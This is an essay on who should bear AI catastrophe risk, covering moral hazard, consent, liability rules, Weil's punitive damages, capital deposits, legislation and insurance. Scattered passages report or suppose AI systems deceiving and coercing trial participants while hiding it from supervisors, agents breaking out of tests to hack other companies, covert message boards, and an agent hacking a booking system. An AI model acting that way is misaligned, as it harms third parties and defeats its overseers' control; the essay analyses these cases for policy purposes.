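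Arrow and Lind showed when a state can bear risk at almost no cost. Foldes and Rees observe that the theorem, if it applied generally, would also support state participation in private investments. But Arrow and Lind assume that the probabilities of a project's gains and losses are the same whoever bears them. If the state shared a private developer's risk, the developer's managers would still choose the safeguards, and they might choose differently once taxpayers were paying for accidents.

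### When public cover weakens prevention

A developer plans to release an AI agent that helps run power grids. The agent has a 10 percent chance of causing a blackout that would cost households and businesses $50 billion. The developer can halve that chance by spending $1 billion on safeguards, and it has enough assets to pay for the whole loss.

A developer that has to pay for the loss buys the safeguards, because they save it an expected $2.5 billion. It doesn't buy them if the state promises to cover the loss, because they would then save it nothing. This is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss.

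Suppose the company has 10 million owners with equal shares, the state has 250 million taxpayers, and each of these people has the same income and attitude to risk as the $50,000 household.

| Who pays for a blackout | Safeguards | Expected loss | Cost of risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.24 billion | $3.74 billion |
| State | $0 | $5 billion | $0.02 billion | $5.02 billion |
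| Developer pays the first $20 billion, state the rest | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.04 billion | $3.54 billion |
| State, with safeguards required by law | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.01 billion | $3.51 billion |

Taxpayers can bear the risk at a much lower cost than the company's owners, but full public cover still raises the total cost by almost $1.3 billion. Full cover would be worthwhile only if the company had fewer than about 2.5 million owners, each standing to lose $20,000 or more.

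Splitting the loss keeps most of the benefit of spreading it. If the developer faces a 10 percent chance of paying $20 billion, halving that chance saves it $1 billion on average, which is just enough to pay for the safeguards. Franzoni (2026) likewise finds that when nobody can buy insurance, the best damages under strict liability are less than full compensation, and that they should be higher for victims who are poorer or more averse to risk.

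Legally required safeguards do slightly better in the table, but they depend on officials knowing which safeguards work and checking that the developer uses them. The Cato Institute argues that private insurers can sometimes do this better than the government, because they have better information and compete for customers. An insurer that could verify the safeguards would charge about $2.5 billion less for full cover if the developer used them, so the developer would again have a reason to buy the safeguards.

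The people protected by a compensation scheme may also become less careful. Posner cites research suggesting that workers' compensation, which pays injured employees regardless of fault, may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. He calls its effect unclear, in reply to Calabresi's claim that it had greatly reduced workplace accidents. A hospital that expected full compensation for an AI system's mistakes might likewise check the system's output less often.

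### Making those who gain carry the risk

These calculations count a blackout only as a cost. Coleman (2005), in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, objects that this leaves out features of accidents that could matter more, such as whether someone violated another person's rights. He considers the discussion of justice and fairness the weakest part of Calabresi's book, and Calabresi agrees that his treatment of justice was inadequate.

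One principle of fairness is that those who gain from a risky activity should bear its risks. If a developer keeps the profits and strangers suffer the accidents, the strangers are in effect subsidizing the developer. This principle protects some people in Chakravorti's register of AI harms more than others. The person whom a Dutch algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud gained nothing from it. A Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying too much on an algorithm may have gained something from using it, and so has a weaker complaint on this ground.

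In Arrow and Lind's model, the taxpayers who carry the risk also get the gains. If a government only guarantees a private developer's losses, taxpayers carry that risk without sharing in the gains.

The benefit principle is less clear when gains spread widely. If AI lowers everyone's electricity bills, it seems fair for taxes to cover a share of the losses. But people don't normally owe money for a benefit they never asked for, and it seems harsh to tell the victims of a blackout that their cheaper electricity was compensation. The principle is more convincing as a way to divide losses than as a justification for putting people in danger.

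### Grave risk without consent

The argument from consent is a direct challenge to developing the most capable AI. It can be set out in five steps:

1. Each person has a claim that others not expose them to a grave risk of death or ruin.
2. Others may expose them to such a risk only if they consent, or if a fair procedure that gives them a say permits it.
3. Frontier developers are exposing people to a grave risk.
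4. Most of those people have not consented, and no fair procedure has permitted it.
5. The developers are therefore wronging them, even if the expected benefits exceed the expected harm and no disaster ever happens.

The third step is a factual claim. Anthropic's own chief executive has put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilization at 10 to 25 percent, which would easily support it. The first two steps are moral claims. If they covered every risk, they would forbid most of modern life, including driving, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk of death without asking them.

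The word "grave" avoids that conclusion. Road accidents kill roughly 40,000 people a year in the United States, or about one resident in 8,500, and a single driver adds a tiny fraction of that risk. Most people also benefit from roads, and legislatures set the rules for using them. Still, it is hard to say where a risk becomes grave, and a limit that applied to each developer separately would be easy to evade. Ten developers that each created a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone would together create a risk of about 1 percent, so the limit has to apply to AI development as a whole.

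Another reply is that elected governments can consent on behalf of their citizens, as they already do when they permit nuclear plants, airports and chemical works that some citizens might object to. This answers much of the argument within one country, but only if the government has understood the danger and decided to accept it. Even a proper vote may not entitle a majority to risk everyone's lives, just as it doesn't entitle them to take away a minority's basic rights.

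Some defenders of efficient rules rely on consent that people would have given if asked. Wagner cites a 1980 article in which Posner supported wealth maximization by presuming that people consent to efficient institutions. The presumption is reasonable for rules that people live under for decades, because they lose from some decisions but gain from more. It is much weaker for a catastrophe, because there may be no later gains to make up for the loss.

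Foreigners have no vote in the developer's country, so its government can't consent for them. Their own governments could consent through a treaty. But if every country had to agree, any one of them could block a technology that would help all the others, or demand large concessions for its approval. A fair international procedure would therefore have to overrule some objectors, while giving them a real hearing and a share of the protection and benefits.

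Future people can't consent to anything, so requiring their actual consent would forbid every choice with lasting effects, even a choice to stop developing AI. The most a government can do is act as their trustee and ask what they could reasonably accept. This is difficult because AI may affect which people are born. Someone who would never have existed without AI can hardly complain that it left them worse off, yet it would still be wrong to leave them a ruined world.

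### How cautious to be on other people's behalf

A government acting as a trustee has to choose an attitude to risk. It could consider only expected values, be as cautious as its citizens, or be more cautious than they are.

For small, independent risks, the first two approaches agree, as Arrow and Lind showed. They diverge when the stakes are large. Suppose a program would remove every household's 1 percent chance of losing 90 percent of its income, at a cost of $2,000 per household. A risk-neutral official would reject it, because the expected loss is only $450. Households with a relative risk aversion of 2 would pay about $4,100 for it, and those with a relative risk aversion of 1 would pay about $1,100. An official who wanted to respect citizens' preferences would have to overrule one group, because the program protects everyone or no one.

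The right balance depends partly on who bears the risk. Gollier (2003), in *Collective Risk-Taking Decisions with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, argues that someone fully insured by others should have no influence on the group's estimate of the odds. By that reasoning, investors' optimism about AI shouldn't count when a government estimates the likelihood of a harm that will fall entirely on others. Gollier also finds that the beliefs of people who tolerate more risk should count for more, but this assumes that the group shares its risks efficiently, which isn't possible for a risk like a pandemic because people can't take on each other's share of it.

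A government cannot easily follow its citizens' caution, even when they all agree. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, Hayashi (2020) considers two modest requirements: society should prefer one gamble to another if everyone does, and it should become more cautious if everyone does. He proves that a government whose choices follow expected utility theory can meet both only by copying the risk attitude of a single person among those who rank risk-free outcomes the same way.

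Adding up people's utilities can lead a society to take more risk when its members become more cautious. Suppose a society of two people must choose between a certain outcome, in which one gets $90,000 and the other $10,000, and a coin toss that gives them either $50,000 each or $42,000 each. If both are risk-neutral, society chooses the certain outcome, because its total is $100,000 and the coin toss averages $92,000. If both become risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of income, total utility is 400 for the certain outcome and averages about 429 for the coin toss, so society takes the gamble. This happens because the sum of their new utilities also favors equality, and the gamble's results are more equal.

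Hayashi thinks society can resolve this either by letting people's attitudes to risk affect how it ranks outcomes that involve no risk, or by no longer treating those attitudes as purely a matter of taste. In both cases, an official can't determine the right degree of caution from a survey alone.

The philosopher Lara Buchak has defended a more cautious rule. When people's attitudes to risk are unknown, someone choosing for them should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. People may gamble with their own savings, but they expect a trustee to be more careful. But refusing a technology can also be a gamble. A cautious official who delays a medical AI system may protect people from its errors while leaving others to die of diseases it could have cured.

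Extra caution makes the most sense when a loss is irreversible and people can't opt out. It would make little difference to the independent $10 billion project, which even very cautious taxpayers should accept.

### Individual prospects and final outcomes

People who agree about the odds and the right amount of caution can still disagree about what to evaluate. They might judge a policy by the prospects it gives each person beforehand, or by how everyone ends up. Suppose a government has to choose one of three policies for Ana and Ben, and a coin toss decides anything left to chance.

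| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ana bears the loss | Ana loses $20,000 | Ana loses $20,000 |
| The coin picks one of them | Ana loses $20,000 | Ben loses $20,000 |
| They share the same fate | Both lose $20,000 | Neither loses anything |

The total expected loss is $20,000 under each policy, but letting the coin decide seems fairer than always choosing Ana because it gives her a chance of avoiding the loss. Someone who looks only at final outcomes, and doesn't care who the loser is, sees no difference between the two policies. The economist Peter Diamond raised this kind of objection in 1967 to John Harsanyi's theorem on adding up individual utilities, which Hayashi's proof uses.

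Ana and Ben each have a 50 percent chance of losing whether one loser is picked at random or they share the same fate, so the two policies are equivalent to someone who considers only individual prospects. Judging by final outcomes, a person who dislikes inequality would prefer the shared fate, and a person who especially fears many people losing at once would prefer a single loser. AI systems can resemble all three policies. A biased fraud detector may keep harming the same group, a less biased one may make random errors, and a flaw in a model that everyone uses may harm everyone at once.

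The two ways of judging can also disagree about whether to go ahead at all. Suppose an AI product gives each of a million people a benefit worth $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of death. If a life is valued at $10 million, that risk is equivalent to losing $10, so each person's prospects improve by $90. In the final outcome, on average, one person dies so that the others can each gain $100. If the developer knew beforehand who would die, hardly anyone would think those gains justified the release.

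Arrow and Lind's theorem concerns people's prospects, because its test is whether each taxpayer's expected utility rises. The state can reduce the conflict between prospects and outcomes by compensating people who lose money, leaving them about as well off as they expected to be, but it can't do this for people who die.

### One release under all four tests

We can now apply all the tests to the power-grid agent. Its release should bring $5 billion to the developer's shareholders and $15 billion to domestic households through lower bills. The grid connects to a neighboring country of 40 million people, where nobody uses the agent. A blackout would kill 1,000 people and cause $50 billion of damage, with 250 of the deaths and $10 billion of the damage in the neighboring country.

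| Test | Who should hold the $50 billion loss |
|---|---|
| Cheapest preventer | The developer, because it can halve the risk for $1 billion |
| Cheapest bearer | Taxpayers, because they can spread the loss most thinly |
| Benefit | Shareholders $12.5 billion, households at home $37.5 billion, neighbors nothing |
| Consent | No particular party, but people in danger need a say before the release |

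Dividing the loss in proportion to benefit would undermine prevention. If the developer's share were only $12.5 billion, the safeguards would save it an expected $625 million, less than their $1 billion cost. Making the developer pay the full amount might satisfy both tests more closely than it first appears, because the developer could charge the utilities more for its agent, and households would then contribute through their bills. If competition kept the price down, shareholders would bear a larger share of the loss than they received of the benefits.

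With the safeguards in place, a resident of the developer's country has about a 1 in 6.7 million chance of dying in a blackout. That is far lower than the yearly risk from road accidents, so ordinary approval by an elected government should be enough. The neighbors face about twice that risk, get no benefit and have no vote, so their government has a good case for taking part in the decision and for compensation if the grid fails. Someone who judges by final outcomes would add that a blackout would kill 1,000 people, however small each person's risk was.

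If the release instead had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the first three tests could not settle who should pay, because nobody would be left to pay if that happened. The consent test would still apply. Each person would face a 1 in 100 chance of death, 85 times the yearly risk from road accidents, and could have a say only before the release.

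## Liability: making developers pay for harm

A court can make a developer pay for harm after a release, whereas the public can only consent beforehand. Liability turns the risk to third parties back into a financial risk for the company that created it. The developer of the power-grid agent would buy safeguards if it had to pay for a blackout, but not if the state paid. How well liability works depends on what victims have to prove and whether the company can pay them.

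### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule excuses a company that took reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm anyway. Both rules encourage care if the company can afford the damages, but they differ in how much risky activity they allow.

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that makes bookings and payments. Each customer's agent is expected to do $300 of harm to outsiders a year, which $50 of monitoring would reduce to $120. The company earns $400 from each business customer and $100 from each casual user, and nobody else benefits.

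| Rule | Monitoring | Who gets the agent | Society's gain per business customer | Society's gain per casual user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | Both groups | $100 | −$200 |
| Negligence | Yes | Both groups | $230 | −$70 |
| Strict liability | Yes | Business customers only | $230 | $0 |

Under negligence, a company that monitors its agents owes nothing for the remaining $120 of harm. It makes $50 from each casual user, so it keeps serving them while outsiders bear the harm. Under strict liability, it has to pay the $120, so it stops serving them.

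Strict liability also encourages companies to look for new safety methods. Suppose an untried technique would cost $20 per customer and cut the remaining harm by $60. A strictly liable company would adopt it, but a company liable only for negligence probably wouldn't, because courts usually judge care by established practice. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that this matters especially for AI, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field.

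American law uses both rules. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor, explains that people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for injuries even if they took precautions. The law calls such activities abnormally dangerous, meaning that they are uncommon and create large risks even when people are careful. He argues that frontier AI development is similar. Using AI is no longer uncommon, but only a few companies train frontier models, so a court's decision might depend on whether it considered the use of AI or the training of frontier models.

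Liability for defective products is strict in name, but *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that it has moved toward negligence. Someone injured by a bad design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Liability without fault now applies mainly to manufacturing defects, such as a faulty brake in an otherwise sound line of cars. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a dangerous flaw will usually count as a design defect, and its victims will have to meet the harder test.

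### Weil's punitive damages

Neither rule does much about a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer or destroy the courts. Weil proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, to reflect the catastrophe that might have happened.

Weil gives the example of an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't find enough willing participants, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would award each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, so that the company pays the $2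 billion now.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a general formula for one victim's punitive damages:

punitive damages = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

- *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, $2 billion in the example.
- *C*ₚ is the victim's own loss, and *C*ₜ is all the compensable harm that the company's conduct was expected to cause.
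- *E*ₚ measures how closely the victim's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the chance of such an injury also halve the chance of catastrophe. *E*ₐ is the average of this measure across all the compensable harm.

Because of the last ratio, more of the money goes to victims of the most informative accidents. Suppose half the harm in the trial came from the system's deception, with a link of 1, and half came from ordinary dosing errors, with a link of 0.2, so the average link is 0.6. Each deceived participant would receive about $33 million in punitive damages and each victim of a dosing error about $7 million. The total would still be $2 billion.

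The example works only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If its probability was 10 percent, *C*ₜ was $1 million instead of $10 million, and the formula gives total punitive damages of $20 billion. A company with a 10 percent chance of paying $20 billion expects to pay $2 billion, as Weil intends. But he also suggests that courts could use the harm the system actually did as *C*ₜ. The award would then be $2 billion, and the company would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk.

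### Causation, estimates and insolvency

Proving causation should be easier in Weil's scheme than after a catastrophe, because the victims only have to show what caused their own injuries. But some of the most important effects of AI development, including much of the harm from developers racing each other, would give nobody a legal claim. Weil imagines Meta publishing a model that terrorists modify to build a bioweapon. Meta could plausibly be liable for that. But if Chinese developers instead learned from the model and caught up, and OpenAI responded by releasing a dangerous system too early, no court would hold Meta responsible.

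Judges and juries would also have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that experts test whether a model could cause each kind of catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. If there is a 20 percent chance that the system is capable and a 1 percent chance that a capable system would act, the risk is 0.2 percent, as in the clinical trial. But if the company's expert puts the second figure at 0.1 percent and the victims' expert puts it at 10 percent, the total award could range from $200 million to $20 billion.

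Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such estimates, and that a jury would know more than a regulator because it would have seen the system fail. The first point is right, although a safety rule can be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates, while the size of a damages award changes with the estimate. The second is less convincing because Weil's method relies on what a reasonable person would have estimated before deployment. The accident can help experts choose which dangers to examine, but it shouldn't change the probabilities.

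Insolvency is the most serious problem. If the accident in the clinical trial had only a 0.1 percent chance, the punitive damages would have to be $2 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day of trading. Damages for extinction would be even harder to cover, because killing 8 billion people, at $10 million per life, is a loss of $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that would justify $80 billion in damages, which a large developer might be able to pay. But a company worth $1.75 trillion couldn't pay the damages for a risk greater than about 1 in 46,000, and Anthropic's chief executive has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more.

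Weil wants the law to require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more capable. He accepts that his scheme works poorly if a catastrophe is likely to come without warning. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also conceded that developers might learn to prevent the accidents that trigger punitive damages without making their systems much safer. For instance, a company could train its system to recruit patients honestly without stopping it from deceiving people in other settings. The punitive damages formula is meant to prevent this by giving the most weight to accidents closely linked to catastrophe, but courts would have to measure those links correctly.

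Existing law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to award many times the victim's loss. In the clinical trial, the punitive damages are 200 times the loss. State courts could change these rules, but Weil prefers legislation, because developers need to know the rules before they decide what to build.

### Capital posted before deployment

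Tan, who modeled the race to deploy AGI, suggests requiring developers to set aside capital before they deploy a system. A developer would place the capital with an independent custodian or in a separate legal entity that issues a catastrophe bond. It would get the capital back once the system proved safe, but would lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

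Because the penalty comes before any disaster, it answers the objection that nobody can pay after extinction. The deposit can deter a reckless release, but it can't compensate anyone if the release kills everyone.

In the earlier race example, AGI had a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and deploying first was worth $2.6 trillion more than waiting. Losing a deposit of more than $2.6 trillion would remove that advantage. Tan's formula implies a deposit ten times as large, $26 trillion, because it assumes the developer loses the money only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. But under his own rule, a developer that deploys without certification always forfeits the deposit, so if regulators enforce the rule as he describes it, deposits can be much smaller than his formula suggests.

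The deposits would still be enormous. Tan accepts that no company or government could post enough to cover global ruin, and he expects the scheme to work best against severe but survivable disasters. Even with a smaller deposit, AGI would have to be worth more before players would race to build it. But someone who expected AGI to bring lasting dominance might be happy to lose the deposit.

Deposits would hurt small developers more than large ones. Suppose a developer must post a $10 billion deposit. If its investors require a 10 percent return on that money and the custodian earns 4 percent on safe bonds, the deposit costs the developer the 6 percent difference, or $600 million a year. That is about 0.03 percent of the value of a $1.75 trillion company, but a startup worth $2 billion could not raise the deposit.

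Regulators could reduce the burden by setting deposits according to how dangerous a model is. Most startups build on other companies' models and would owe no deposit. A startup that trained a dangerous model would owe as much as a large company, which seems fair, since it would be even less able to pay for a disaster. Deposits would still protect incumbents from new competitors, though in some theoretical models of the AI race, having fewer competitors makes AGI safer.

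### What American law covers

The Trump administration wants to rely mainly on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, think this would work better than new rules. On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It didn't say what would happen to developers that didn't comply.

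*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent also ruled out a "liability shield" for AI companies. He objected to companies warning of a 10 percent chance of extinction while asking the government to take over responsibility. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, he held OpenAI's management responsible. This is a good argument against weakening liability, but it does not make existing liability adequate, because no one could sue after human extinction.

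Existing law may also fail in much smaller cases. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." A victim might still sue for negligence, but Eastland reports that few precedents define how careful AI companies have to be.

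It is also unclear how courts will divide blame between developers and users. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent itself allegedly chose to do this by hacking the booking system and removing someone else.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that courts look at how the person and the AI system planned the harmful act. If the relationship resembled hiring an independent contractor, the developer would be liable. The developer would probably be liable in the fitness case, unless the user had told the agent to break in. This approach requires good records of what happened, and the paper accepts that strict liability serves victims better without them.

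A White House framework from March 2026 is clearer about deliberate misuse. According to The Fulcrum, it says developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Bessent was discussing agents that escaped their developer's control, so the two positions don't conflict. But if Congress adopted the framework's position without exceptions, a developer would have no financial reason to make its model harder for terrorists to use.

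### Bills that would widen liability

Several proposals would make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Companies deploying AI would be liable as developers if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Courts could not enforce contracts that waived users' rights or unreasonably limited liability. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office has similar rules and would also let federal and state attorneys general sue.

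Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed a bill on AI agents that hack. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by senators to make both developers and users civilly and criminally liable. In the House, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, has written a model bill for states.

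| Proposal | When a developer would have to pay |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Its product was defective, lacked adequate warnings or broke an express warranty |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | It failed to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills |
| Trahan's draft | Its AI caused harm, even if it took reasonable care |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Its frontier model caused catastrophic harm, even without a defect |

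The first two proposals mostly keep a fault test, and the other two impose strict liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts startups, universities and users, and it bars developers from arguing in their defense that a model "acted on its own." But it applies strict liability only to catastrophes, which developers are least likely to be able to pay for. The bill would matter most for disasters large enough to qualify but small enough for the developer to survive. Weil's scheme would complement the bill by collecting money after smaller accidents.

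### Blocking a model instead of paying for harm

Anthropic's draft bill aims mainly to prevent harm. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI system escaping human control. Developers would also have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access.

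Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block the model, and the court would consider how blocking it would harm the developer, its users and the public. One critic pointed out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has said it will revise this wording.

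Evaluators could certify themselves under the draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Tan's deposits would achieve little if developers could get safety certificates from evaluators like these.

Some nonprofits have asked a court to stop development directly. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and others sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported that month. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

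A court order to stop would work even against a company that could never pay for the harm, and a judge could issue it before an accident happened. But the judge would have to decide whether the danger outweighs all the benefits of the most advanced AI, and Calabresi ranked prohibition as the approach that requires the most knowledge.

### The case for limiting liability

Unlike the developer in the booking example, most developers don't capture all the benefits of their products, so strict liability can stop them from releasing something useful. Suppose a diagnostic model would bring $10 billion of benefits, of which its developer would earn $3 billion, and its errors would do an expected $4 billion of harm despite reasonable care. Society would gain $6 billion, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion and withhold the model. Under negligence, the developer would release the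 model because it wouldn't be liable for harm that occurred despite reasonable care.

Weil would keep strict liability and subsidize the benefits. A subsidy of a little over $1 billion would be enough for the developer to release the model, and halving the model's errors would still save the developer $2 billion. If the law instead made the developer pay only half of each victim's loss, the developer would also release the model, but halving the errors would save it only $1 billion. The subsidy is better if officials can identify useful products, but otherwise they may be paying for a race between developers.

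Uncertainty adds to the cost. Suppose a company has a 1 percent chance of having to pay $100 billion. The expected cost is $1 billion. If 10 million people with the $50,000 household's income and attitude to risk own the company equally, the cost of risk adds another $0.2 billion. That additional cost would be much higher for a company with a few large owners. If courts also sometimes blame developers for harm they didn't cause, even a careful company may avoid a valuable but legally risky field such as medicine.

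Senator Cynthia Lummis made a version of this argument for her 2025 bill, which would limit developers' civil liability when professionals use their tools. Her office warned of "unbounded legal risk," according to NBC News. The bill would not protect developers who acted recklessly or committed willful misconduct. In its framework, the White House also urges Congress to avoid open-ended liability, and Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's proposals would set American AI back.

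Limits on developers' liability make the most sense where a doctor or lawyer can check the AI system's work and may be able to prevent harm at the lowest cost. They make much less sense when an AI agent hacks a stranger, who has no way to check what the agent does. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, considers a compromise in which developers receive immunity in return for outside audits and disclosure. That could work for well-understood risks, but a developer with immunity would have little reason to do more than the auditors required.

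### European law and claims across borders

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects without proof of fault. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If a case is too technical for a victim to prove fully, courts can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows this is likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes such reforms as a response to victims' difficulty in obtaining evidence about AI.

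The directive leaves some large gaps. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. The 10,000 firms that each lost $1 million because of one flawed model would get nothing. Neither would a person wrongly flagged for fraud by an algorithm, unless the mistake harmed their health. A developer can also usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defense could matter a great deal for AI models that behave in ways nobody predicted.

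A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue companies that were at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, so claims outside the product rules still depend on each country's own law.

Victims outside the developer's country also have to work out which country's courts can hear their case and whose law applies. OpenAI, for example, has admitted that its agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board and broke into a private Australian government health portal, according to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He didn't go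 ahead. If a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model and the chatbot gives harmful advice, patients can probably sue the local company, but it is unclear whether they have a claim against the American developer.

Governments can make foreign companies easier to sue. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States. The European directive lets victims claim against the importer or European representative of a foreign manufacturer. These rules help people in large markets that developers want to enter, but do little for people in countries whose markets developers can do without.

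A victim who wins at home may still have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment if the developer keeps its assets abroad. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, would enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts it is feasible. Without such a treaty, a developer has little financial reason to prevent harm in countries whose courts can't seize its assets.

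## Insurance: which AI risks can be pooled privately

A judgment against a developer is worth only as much as the developer can pay, and insurance can add to that amount. Insurers pool risks, using premiums from many customers to pay the few who suffer losses. Four conditions largely determine whether this works for an AI risk:

- There are many separate risks, so that one customer's loss doesn't make the others' losses more likely.
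- The insurer can estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be.
- The worst case is small enough for the insurer to pay.
- The insurer can control moral hazard, for instance by checking that customers take precautions.

Billing errors by different AI tools at different clinics meet all four conditions. A model that someone uses to create a pathogen fails at least the first three. For risks between these extremes, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* points out that a lot depends on insurers' appetite for the risk. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, but he did the research before he joined and the company did not fund it.

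### What correlation does to a pool

Suppose an insurer sells *N* policies. The loss on each has a standard deviation of *σ*, and any two losses have a correlation of *ρ*.

1. The variance of the total loss is *Nσ*² from the policies themselves, plus *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*² from the links between them.
2. Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average loss, *σ*²[*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*].
3. Taking the square root gives:

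standard deviation of the average loss = *σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

As *N* grows, the second term under the root shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same. The table shows how much of a single policy's standard deviation is left in the average.

| Number of policies | Correlation of 0 | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
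| 1 million | 0.1% | 10% | 32% |

With a correlation of 0.1, an insurer gains almost nothing by growing from 100 policies to a million.

Even a correlation of 0.1 between firms' losses can expose an insurer to a very bad year. The 10,000 firms in the earlier example each have a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million because of an AI product. Their losses would have a correlation of 0.1 if about 68 firms had a loss in 99 years out of 100, and a shared flaw hit about 3,230 of them in the remaining year. The average would still be 100 firms a year, but in most years the insurer would see fewer claims than it expected and might conclude that it was charging too much.

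### Capital and premiums

An insurer needs enough money to pay claims in a bad year. Premiums cover only part of it, and capital from investors covers the rest. European rules require insurers to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200. If, for example, investors want a 10 percent return on this capital and the insurer earns 4 percent on it in safe bonds, customers have to pay the remaining 6 percent through their premiums.

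| | Independent losses | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $100 million | $100 million |
| Claims in a 1-in-200 year | $127 million | $3.23 billion |
| Capital from investors | $25 million | $2.95 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $1.5 million | $177 million |
| Premium per firm | $10,150 | $27,700 |

The expected loss is the same in both columns, but correlation nearly triples the premium. A large firm would probably rather bear the risk itself than pay $27,700 to avoid an expected loss of $10,000. A small firm might still buy the policy if a $1 million loss would ruin it. A private insurer has to hold the $3.23 billion before the flaw appears, whereas a state could raise it through taxes afterward.

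The insurer can also exclude the shared flaw. The premium would then fall to about $7,000, but each firm would be uninsured in the one year when thousands of others were in trouble too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers, for now, exclude losses that start with a failure at the company that supplies the model. According to the report, more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three such companies, so the exclusion removes a large part of the risk from coverage. Its lead author is Trout, and its many co-authors include other AIUC staff and employees of insurers, brokers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

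### The market in 2025 and 2026

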